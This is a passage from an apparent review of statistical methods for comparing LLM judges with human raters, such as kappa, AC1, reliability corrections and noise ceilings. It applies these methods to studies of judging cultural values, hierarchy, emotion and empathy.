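Some statisticians think that when kappa is low despite high raw agreement, the fault lies in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this combination a paradox and attributes it to very common outcomes or to raters who strongly favour one label. On this view, a judge that correctly recognises 90 harmless replies should get credit for them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

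With two labels, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at 0.5 however often raters use each one. It therefore equals 2pₒ − 1 and contains no more information than raw agreement. It gives 0.80 for both respect and threats. AC1 replaces pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "acceptable" labels. Kilem Gwet, who invented it, assumed that raters guess on some items and are certain about the rest, and he took a lopsided mix of labels as a sign that they seldom guess. AC1 gives 0.80 for respect and 0.89 for threats, so it is higher in the domain where the two raters never flagged the same reply.

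Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree, so AC1 compares agreement with expected disagreement. In their example, both raters say "yes" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible when each says "yes" that often. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. They also warn against describing AC1 values with verbal grades designed for kappa, such as "substantial". Kowalska and colleagues consider such grades somewhat arbitrary even for kappa.

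Vach and Gerke have the better argument if the judge's job is to catch rare threats, because nothing in the example shows that the judge can find the threats a person would find. But kappa is unstable when one label is rare. If the judge changed four of its 100 threat labels so that it still flagged five replies, but two of them were replies the person had also flagged, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.37. Four such changes to the respect labels would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.88. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than several kinds of kappa when samples were small and labels unbalanced. They advise researchers to choose the main statistic before seeing the results, and to report raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative statistic.

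Reporting agreement on each label separately is also useful. Agreement on "unacceptable" is twice the number of items both raters rejected, divided by the total number of rejections they made. That gives 90/100 = 0.90 for respect and 0/10 = 0 for threats. The vets in Kowalska and colleagues' study reached 94% agreement on approvals but only 22% on rejections. These two figures show much more clearly than a kappa of 0.18 where the vets disagreed.

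In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.84 on instruction following and 0.49 on toxicity come from datasets with different mixes of labels, so some of the gap may reflect the label mix rather than how well the model judges either domain.

### Noisy raters

Human scores contain random error, and this lowers the correlation that any judge can reach with them. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

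corrected r = observed r / √(judge reliability × human reliability)

Suppose a judge with a reliability of 0.90 has a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings in two domains, emotion and harm. If human reliability is 0.36 for emotion and 0.81 for harm, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.36), or about 0.53, for emotion but only about 0.35 for harm. The judge is therefore better on emotion, even though the raw correlations are equal. Raw correlations can also differ when the judge is equally good in both domains. With a corrected correlation of 0.50 in each, the judge would show 0.28 on emotion and 0.43 on harm, entirely because the human ratings differ in reliability.

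Reliability also depends on how many people rate each item. If one rater has a reliability of R₁, the mean of n raters has:

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

Eight raters with an individual reliability of 0.36 have a joint reliability of 0.82. If the emotion study used one rater per item and the harm study used eight, the raters in both studies could therefore be equally consistent, even though the figure for emotion is low and the one for harm is high.

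The highest expected correlation between a perfect judge and human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. This limit is often called the noise ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculated it for ratings of how safe streets look to pedestrians. One person's rating had a reliability of 0.138, which puts the ceiling at 0.37. The ceiling would rise to 0.78 with ten ratings per image and 0.87 with twenty.

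This ceiling is much higher than the correlation a typical human rater reaches. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) gives a formula, √(R₁ × Rₙ), for the correlation expected from a judge that makes as much random error as one human rater. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of language learners. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect judge could have correlated with it at 0.99. The formula gives only 0.60 for a single rater, close to the 0.62 the study measured. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 would exceed the formula's figure for a single rater but remain far below the 0.99 ceiling.

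### When the correction fails

The correction relies on three assumptions that Uto lists about human raters' errors: they average out to zero, they are unrelated to the true score, and one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. It also requires the judge's errors to be unrelated to the raters' errors and the reliability figures to be accurate.

The third assumption fails when raters influence each other. The experts who rated summaries for SummEval saw one another's first-round scores, and their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, according to Narayanan. Some experts may have corrected real mistakes and others may have moved towards their colleagues' scores, and either change would raise alpha.

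Reliability estimates can also be too low, which makes the corrected correlation too high. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with short questionnaires, whose reliability is hard to estimate. If the true human reliability for emotion were 0.49 instead of 0.36, the corrected correlation above would be 0.45 rather than 0.53. High reliability in the judge also doesn't rule out bias, because a judge can give the same biased score every time the test is repeated.

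Raters also disagree more about some items than others, so a single error variance may fit none of them well. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling that allows for this variation. Chance matters too, because a model can score above its theoretical ceiling when the sample is limited (*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, 2026).

For questions of value, the most serious failure occurs when the supposed noise is a real difference between groups. Suppose half of a large panel is young and half is old. Two raters from the same age group correlate at 0.72, and two from different groups at 0. A researcher who ignores age would report the average over all pairs, 0.36, as the reliability. If the judge correlates at 0.60 with individual young raters and at 0 with old ones, its average correlation is 0.30, which corrects to 0.53 as before. Correcting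 for each group separately gives about 0.75 for the young raters and 0 for the old. The 0.53 is the judge's correlation with an average of two opinions, which neither group holds. The formula raised the judge's score because it treated the old raters' shared view as error.

Calculating reliability within each group avoids that mistake, but it cannot show that the groups are judging the same thing. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers were both reliable. On coherence, the correction raises the correlation of Narayanan's largest judge with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. The average of the three experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. The experts' scores varied considerably with which system wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system.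 A judge that matched the crowdworkers perfectly would therefore be useless for ranking systems.

### Judge and human must face the same reference

Researchers often correlate a judge with the mean of several raters, then compare the result with the correlation between individual raters. This favours the judge, because averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors and so makes the mean easier to predict. If a judge correlates with one rater at r, and raters correlate with each other at h, its correlation with the mean of n raters is:

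r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)h))

With r = 0.24, h = 0.36 and three raters, the judge's correlation with the average human rating is 0.24 × √(3 / 1.72), or about 0.32. Dividing this by the inter-human figure of 0.36 makes the judge appear to reach 88% of human agreement. But the inter-human figure compares individual raters. The judge's correlation with individual raters is 0.24, which is 67% of the human figure.

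In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five automated judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| What they scored | Judge with one rater | Judge with mean of three | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets the task's requirements | 0.418 | 0.519 | 0.474 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.364 |

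On the task's requirements, the judges reach 88% of the human level of agreement in the fair comparison. Comparing the second column with the third instead makes the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

The advantage grows with larger panels. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the mean of 16 experts, and the experts with one another. It concluded that the judge matched expert opinion more consistently than single experts matched each other. But if the experts had correlated with one another at 0.36, a judge no better than any one of them would have correlated with their mean at 0.57, so the comparison does not show that the judge was better than an expert.

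Researchers can correct this in two ways. They can compare every rater, human or machine, with one other rater at a time, or they can hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the mean of the other people. In the example with three raters, the second method gives a correlation of 0.29 for the judge and 0.44 for the held-out person, and the ratio is again 67%. Majority labels need the same treatment because individual people disagree with them too, as *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out in proposing a test for replacing raters.

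### Shifts, narrow ranges and split groups

If a judge gives every reply exactly one point less than people do, its correlation with them is a perfect 1. Weighted kappa does fall. Uto gives an approximation for the version with squared penalties:

κw ≈ r × 2sXsY / (sX² + sY² + (mX − mY)²)

The letters m and s stand for the means and standard deviations of the judge's and the people's scores. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 1, a correlation of 1 gives a weighted kappa of about 0.67. Kappa also falls when a judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do. This probably contributed to the judges' lower kappa in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, where their scores for meeting the task's requirements were only about 69% as spread out as a human rater's. Weighted kappa was 0.34 between judges and people and 0.46 between people, so the judges reached 73% of the human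 level on kappa, compared with 88% on correlation.

A shift does no harm if the scores only rank systems and the shift is the same for all of them, but it matters a great deal if replies below a fixed score are rejected. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors and a kappa for pass or fail alongside the correlations. The signed average difference is also useful because it shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than people.

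A judge that shifts scores by different amounts for different systems can make equally good systems appear to differ. Researchers sometimes cite high agreement with people to justify running significance tests on a judge's scores. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many agreement statistics, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks significant.

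Correlation also depends on how much the items differ. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the raters' errors a variance of 1, one rater's reliability is 4/5, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.89. If the researchers pick more similar items and the true variance falls to 1, reliability falls to 1/2 and the ceiling to 0.71, even though the raters' errors have not changed. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which judges and people scored whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. Their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.92 over all pairs, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 over the pairs that did match. People had given all the matching pairs high scores, so there was little variation to predict, although the study could not rule out a bias in the judges as well.

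Researchers can also widen the range of scores on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) chose 300 replies from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores before people rated them. Judge–human correlations on single replies ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. According to the study, the wider range raises agreement, so these figures may be too high for ordinary replies.

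A narrow range of scores can also make human raters look more divided than they are. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored model answers about human rights cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14, yet all three ranked the three experimental settings in the same order.

Averages can hide a divided panel. In the example of raters who split evenly between 1 and 5, the judge's 3 matches their mean exactly, but no rater agrees with it, and the earth mover's distance is 2. To use this distance, researchers need a distribution from the judge, for example from repeated runs or from the probabilities it assigns to each score. They also need enough raters, since two small groups from the same population will differ by chance. The distance between two random halves of the human panel is a good benchmark to compare with the distance between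 the judge's distribution and one half. Like soft labels, the distance doesn't record who gave which answer, so researchers still need the results for each group.

### Figures for a fair comparison

To compare a judge's agreement with people in two domains, a reader needs the following for each:

- the number of items and raters, and how often people and the judge used each label, or the mean and spread of their scores;
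- raw agreement and a chance-corrected statistic chosen in advance, with separate agreement on any rare label that matters;
- inter-human agreement on the same items, with the same statistic and against the same reference as the judge;
- the reliability of a single rater and of the panel's average, with the uncorrected correlation beside any corrected one;
- the average signed difference between the judge's scores and people's;
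- where people are divided, the distance between the two distributions and the judge's agreement with each group;
- a confidence interval for the difference between the domains.

Suppose a judge correlates with single raters at 0.24 on emotion and 0.40 on harm, while two people correlate with each other at 0.36 on emotion and 0.60 on harm. The judge reaches two thirds of the human level in both domains, although its raw correlations make it look much better at harm. If it also scores harm one point more severely than people do but shows no such shift on emotion, the domains differ in the direction of its errors but not in how well it ranks replies.

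## How well do judges match people on hierarchy and individualism?

Researchers have given judges different tasks involving hierarchy and individualism. Some judges named the value a text expresses, others scored how deferential or individualist an answer is, and others rated how wrong it is to defy an authority. A judge that agrees with people on one of these tasks may disagree with them on another.

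### Recognising a value and evaluating an answer

Suppose a user asks how to tell a manager that a project plan is wrong, and a chatbot suggests raising it at the next team meeting. A judge can recognise the value at stake just by detecting that the question involves hierarchy, but to evaluate the answer it has to assess whether the suggestion shows the manager enough respect. It could recognise the value correctly and still reject advice that everyone in the user's office would find polite.

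Scoring how far an answer leans towards a value is a third task. A judge might give the same advice 4 out of 5 for individualism, but the score doesn't show whether people in that office would think 4 is too high.

Recognition still matters for evaluation because a judge that misreads respect for an inherited custom as simple obedience will probably apply the wrong standard to an answer about that custom.

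### Recognising hierarchy and individualism in a text

Several of Schwartz's ten values concern hierarchy or group life, especially power, conformity and tradition, while self-direction is the closest to individualism. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise all ten in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. To select the texts, the researchers had two models, GPT-4.1-mini and the specialised ValueLlama, label 43,165 candidates, then chose from the third on which both models agreed. Twelve people then labelled the selected texts independently, with two people labelling each text.

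At least one of the two people chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, ranging from 88% to 99% depending on the value. This test is lenient because any one person matched the models' label 78.1% of the time, and two independent chances at that rate give 95%. With three people per text, the figure would be about 99%. Both people chose the models' label for only 61.1% of the texts.

Two people agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts, less often than a person agreed with the models' label. However, the researchers had already removed the texts on which the models disagreed, and people would probably have found many of those difficult too.

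Chetvergov and colleagues then had 20 other model versions choose the main value in each text. On average, they picked the reference label 68.3% of the time, and it was among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. The best, Gemma-4-26B, picked it 85.9% of the time. The models found 81.8% of the texts about benevolence (care for people close to oneself), but only 60.5% of those about tradition and 47.5% of those about universalism (care for everyone and for nature). Most of the common mistakes ran mainly in one direction:

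| Reference value | Wrong label | Share mislabelled this way | Share mislabelled in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models also labelled security as power about four times as often as their general bias toward certain labels would predict. The mistakes about tradition and security matter most for hierarchy. In the texts that most models mislabelled, they tended to treat inherited customs as obedience and protective control as dominance.

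Overall, the models' labels overstated openness to change, the group that includes self-direction, by 4.9 percentage points. They understated conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition, by 3.0 points. A developer who used these labels to describe a set of answers would see somewhat too much independence and too little concern for custom and rules. The same confusions appeared in the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the reference label, so errors in the reference don't fully explain them. Some may come from the prompt, which gave the models only the names of the values, while the people had a guide with definitions and examples.

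Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, tested how well language models recognize Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They had GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 label statements from Kialo, an online debate site, in English and Chinese. The models first chose which dimensions were relevant to each statement, then scored what agreeing with it would imply, from −2 to +2 with no zero. For example, the models scored agreement with mandatory organ donation at −2 for individualism, meaning strongly collectivist, and agreement with abolishing the Electoral College at −1 for power distance, meaning a slight preference for equality.

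Four people from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe checked 81 labels on 56 of the statements. They confirmed 94.65% of the models' judgments that a dimension was relevant. They did not check the dimensions that the models had rejected, so this figure doesn't measure how many relevant dimensions the models missed. They also gave their own scores from −2 to +2, which the researchers compared with the models' scores. The last column of the table roughly estimates how far apart two panels of similar people would be.

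| Dimension | Average gap between two people | Gap between the models' median and the people's median | Estimated gap between the medians of two human panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Individualism | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Masculinity | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

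Negru and colleagues conclude from the first two columns of figures that the models' scores are generally well aligned with people's. But the comparison favours the models, because it compares the gap between the models' median and the people's median with the average gap between individual people. If two people score a statement −1 and two score it +1, the average gap between two people is 1.33 and their median is 0. If the models' eight scores split in the same way, their median is also 0, so the measured error is 0 even though no person or model gave a score of 0.

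The last column gives a fairer comparison by estimating how far a second human panel would be from the first. The estimates assume that people's scores vary independently around a shared average and follow a bell curve. The median of four people would then differ from the median of eight others by, on average, about 48% of the gap between two individuals. The models did about as well as a second panel would on power distance, individualism and masculinity. On uncertainty avoidance and indulgence, where people agreed with each other much more, the models were nearly twice as far from the people as a second panel would be.

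These estimates are approximate. Each dimension has about 13 labels on average, the scale has only four values, and the eight scores come from four models, all from 2025 or earlier. Large disagreements between people can also hide model bias. Still, there is no sign in the results that the models were especially bad at recognising power distance or individualism.

Moral foundations theory also covers authority and loyalty. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort words for values into six moral foundations, then compared 13,848 of its labels with the majority choice of a jury of three models. Kappa was 0.70. GPT-5.4 agreed with the jury on 89.7% of the words when the jury was unanimous, but on only 60.6% when it split two to one. Disagreement was greatest for authority and sanctity, and the jury agreed with only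 67% of GPT-5.4's authority labels.

These figures measure agreement between judges, but Howard and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's labels with people's and reported moderate to substantial agreement overall. A single word gives a judge little context. For example, "discipline" could mean obedience to a superior or self-control.

### Scoring deference and individualism

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, judges and people agreed least about deference. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them rated models from its own developer. The judges and 151 people used the same five statements to rate 300 chatbot replies on five traits. The statement for deference was that the AI "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment". Another trait, guardedness, meant holding back from fully engaging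 with the request.

| Trait | Reliability of people's average ratings | Agreement among judges | Judges and people, single replies | Judges and people, averages per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

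The first three columns of figures are intraclass correlations, and the last column gives ordinary correlations for averages per model. Averaging per model raises agreement for every trait, but agreement is still lowest for deference. When the judges' averages included all 2,500 replies they had rated, the correlation for deference was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.59).

Disagreement among the human raters explains part of the weak match on deference, but probably not all of it. Their ratings of responsiveness were even less reliable, yet the judges matched those much better. Correcting the single-reply correlations for the unreliability of the human ratings also leaves a large gap between deference, which rises from 0.14 to about 0.31, and guardedness, which rises from 0.60 to about 0.91. Correcting for the judges' inconsistency as well gives about 0.41 and 0.95. These corrected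 figures are rough because each reply had only about three human ratings.

The wording of the statement may explain some of the disagreement. A chatbot can warn a student that dropping out of college is risky and still leave the decision to the student. One rater might call this deferential because the student decides, while another might disagree because the chatbot gave its opinion. The study likewise suggests that deference depends on unstated conversational norms.

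This kind of deference has little to do with social hierarchy. The four prompts written to elicit it involved a student leaving college, a cook planning to boil an expensive steak, a draft social media post and a myth about swallowing spiders. None of the users outranked anyone. A chatbot that firmly told an employee to obey the boss would score low on deference here, even though its advice would support hierarchy. The human raters all lived in countries where English is the main language, so the study cannot show how people from societies with greater power distance would rate the replies.

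*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) deals more directly with hierarchy and individualism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, move abroad as the eldest child or challenge a manager. The prompts covered ten countries and produced 840 responses. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.575.

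No person scored the responses, so 0.575 measures only agreement between the two judges. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both judges may share the individualist bias of the models they judged, and recommends adding native speakers from each culture as raters.

The judges also scored autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation. Llama's scores on these three scales had standard deviations below 0.4, compared with DeepSeek's 1.19 for authority and 0.88 for family. Jeripity Venkata considered Llama's scores too tightly clustered to be reliable and dropped them, so DeepSeek was the only judge on the questions closest to hierarchy and family duty.

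The judges' prompt also caused a problem because it defined the ends of the individualism scale but not those of the other three. DeepSeek's average for family orientation was 2.77, which the paper describes first as collectivist and then as giving family duty too little weight. Either description could be right, depending on whether a high score means more individualism or more concern for family. The prompt also named the user's country, so a judge could have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German.

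### Can survey answers replace human raters?

Jeripity Venkata compared the judges' scores of the models' advice with survey anchors instead of human ratings. An anchor is a country's average answer to one question in the World Values Survey, rescaled to a 1–5 range. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. It scored 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria but 0.43 points less for Japan. The paper presents the Japanese result as evidence that the models treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype.

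The anchors account for roughly 90% of the difference between those two gaps. They average about 2.1 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan, while the judges gave the advice an average score of about 3.9 for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan.

The anchors look doubtful. Jeripity Venkata describes rescaling each question between its lowest and highest possible answers. Yet China's anchor is exactly 1.00 and Mexico's exactly 5.00 on the question labelled as authority, and Nigeria's is 1.00 and Japan's 5.00 on divorce. A country's average can reach the end of an answer scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The calculation more likely used the lowest and highest country averages instead. In that case, a survey score of 5 would mean the most individualist country, while a judges' score of 5 would mean strongly individualist advice, so subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

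The paper also gives two values for India's anchor for women's careers, 2.08 in its worked example and 1.00 in the full list. The higher figure matches India's average over all five survey questions.

Some of the questions also fit the dilemmas only loosely. The same question about authority is paired with leaving a degree that one's parents chose, challenging a manager and questioning a doctor. A question about religion is paired with seeing a therapist against the family's wishes. GPT-4o picked the same question as Jeripity Venkata for seven of the ten dilemmas, but this doesn't show that answers to the question predict what people in a country would think of the advice.

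The judges' own scores are easier to interpret. With the anchors added back, the two judges' scores average about 3.1 for advice on challenging a manager and 4.2 for advice on an arranged marriage. The judges therefore saw the marriage advice as more individualist, although human raters might not have.

Howard and colleagues took more care with their survey data. They built country scores for moral foundations from World Values Survey questions and compared them with a separate moral foundations questionnaire in 15 countries. The two sets of country rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.90 for authority, loyalty and sanctity. The correlations for care, equality and proportionality were weak or negative, so the researchers dropped those three. Survey anchors for authority can therefore be reasonable at the country level, but they don't show how a person would judge a particular answer.

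### Judging disobedience and disloyalty

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models short descriptions of immoral acts and compared their ratings of how wrong the acts were with average human ratings. The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people, but they rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. The largest gap was for loyalty, particularly among OpenAI's models.

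A judge with this tendency might rank advice to ignore a grandparent's wishes below more respectful advice, as people would, but still give it a passing score. This is an inference from ratings of short stories, since the study did not have the models grade other models' answers.

A judge can avoid part of this problem if people make the value judgment beforehand. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), each dilemma described an action already labelled as supporting or violating authority, fairness or care. GPT-4o just had to decide whether a model's advice recommended the action. Even on this fairly factual question, it matched the human labels on only 88 of 100 answers, while the two people who labelled them disagreed on just two. The study does not give separate results for authority.

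A judge can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the labels and reasons that people and models gave for 500 ethical scenarios. The models often agreed with the majority of people on the label but gave different weight to harm, respect, promises and other moral grounds. For example, a judge might condemn an insult to a teacher because it hurts the teacher's feelings, while people condemn it because a student owes a teacher respect. They would agree about the insult but might disagree about a breach of etiquette that upset nobody.

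Models' survey answers are weaker evidence of how they judge. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, asked Llama 2 and other older models to answer World Values Survey questions for different countries. The models' answers were closer to people's on ethical norms than on political systems. For China, Llama-2-70B-Chat gave an 86% probability to the answer that having a strong leader who bypasses parliament and elections is "good", while 60% of respondents there chose "bad". The model was wrong about public opinion, but a model could make that mistake and still grade an answer about leadership as people would.

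### Is hierarchy harder to judge or only harder to rate?

People seem to find hierarchy difficult to rate in some datasets. In the debate statements, the average gap between two people's ratings was more than twice as large for power distance as for long-term orientation. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) also reports that people agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness.

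That study suggests that some of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between raters. Its researchers trained a model to predict each rater's labels and compared it with an ordinary fine-tuned language model. Predicting raters individually improved F1, a measure that combines missed labels and false alarms, by 19.9% for authority, 11.4% for loyalty, 10.4% for care and 6.8% for fairness. If raters disagreed about authority only through carelessness, knowing who gave a label should not help so much.

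Human raters agree least on authority in some datasets but not in others. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports agreement between human raters as PABAK, an adjusted kappa that depends only on raw agreement. On Twitter posts, authority scored 0.52, the lowest of the five foundations, and care scored 0.71. On Reddit comments, authority scored 0.78 and care 0.67. The reversal may partly reflect how often the raters used each label, because PABAK tends to be high for rare labels. The texts, the raters and their training also differed, so neither result shows how hard authority is to label in general.

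The evidence therefore suggests that disagreement over recognising hierarchy in a text reflects a problem with human ratings more than a special weakness in judges. The models matched people on power distance about as well as a second human panel might have, although they sometimes confused tradition with conformity. When judges evaluate behaviour, their milder ratings of disloyalty and disobedience suggest that they may differ from people in a consistent direction, which averaging more human ratings would not remove.

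None of these studies directly compares people's and judges' decisions about whether the same answers show enough respect for rank. They also don't report judge–human agreement separately for family duty and autonomy. The 840 responses in Jeripity Venkata's audit would be a good place to start, since they already have judges' scores and cover both subjects. Several people from each country would need to score the same responses, using the same instructions as the judges and scales with both ends defined.

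## How well do judges match people on emotion and politeness?

Studies of emotion also give language models several tasks. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My sister got the job we both applied for. I'm happy for her." A developer could ask a judge to name the user's emotion, rate how strong it is, or decide whether the chatbot's reply is empathic. The developer could also ask whether it is appropriate for the user to show disappointment in front of the family, and the answer may depend on the country.

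### Naming an emotion and rating its strength

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked every emotion they thought the writer felt and rated its strength from 0 to 3. Of five language models, Qwen2.5-72B named the emotions best, with an average F1 of 0.50. Its scores ranged from 0.80 in Hindi to 0.20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Two random halves of the human raters gave the same answer more than 60% of the time, but this is raw agreement, which is not directly comparable with F1.

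The gap between languages is partly due to differences in the texts. The Hindi raters wrote sentences to express emotion, and about 80% of the test sentences have a single label. The English texts came from social media, and the best model scored 0.66 on them.

For emotion strength, the best language model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, had an average correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings across ten languages. Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain why the correlation wasn't higher, because in Russian a much smaller model trained on human ratings reached 0.88, while the best language model reached 0.62.

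Newer models may judge emotion better. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nine emotions in 450 utterances from therapy. Its intraclass correlation with six human raters averaged 0.74, and agreement among the raters was at least 0.60. *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people at inferring emotions from text alone.

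Emotions are harder to name when the text only describes a situation. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel in 400 situations, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. The majority answers of any two countries matched on only 29% to 55% of situations. When the prompt was in English and named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority answer on 64% of situations for Mexico, 60% for the United States and 40% for India.

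In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on similar situations in seven languages, with 14 emotions to choose from. To measure human agreement, they had two new native speakers per language label 100 of the text items and compared the answers with the reference labels.

| Language | Human alpha | Human F1 | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.81 | 62% |
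| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Arabic | 0.79 | 0.67 | 51% |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 0.65 | 51% |
| Swahili | 0.93 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Chinese | 0.85 | 0.71 | 48% |
| Japanese | 0.88 | 0.75 | 43% |

Human agreement in Japanese was about as high as in English on alpha and only slightly lower on F1, yet the best model was 19 percentage points less accurate in Japanese. Embarrassment and sadness make up 34% of the Japanese labels, but models typically chose them about 20 percentage points less often. Across languages, models favoured more agitated emotions such as surprise and anger.

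These accuracies are probably lower than on ordinary texts, because the researchers deliberately kept situations for which models predicted different emotions in different languages. The alphas may also make the reference labels look more settled than they are, since 79% of the text items also had a valid minority label.

### Empathy, criterion by criterion

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and automated judges on 200 English conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating criteria (21 in total). The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table below shows weighted kappas. The first column is the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare the judge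 and the crowd with the experts' median rating.

| What they rated | Two experts | Judge and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
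| Effort put into the reply | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six criteria) | 0.55–0.65 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.14–0.20 |
| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Overall empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
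| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Median agreement across all 21 criteria is 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the judge and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly as reliable as experts and more reliable than crowdworkers.

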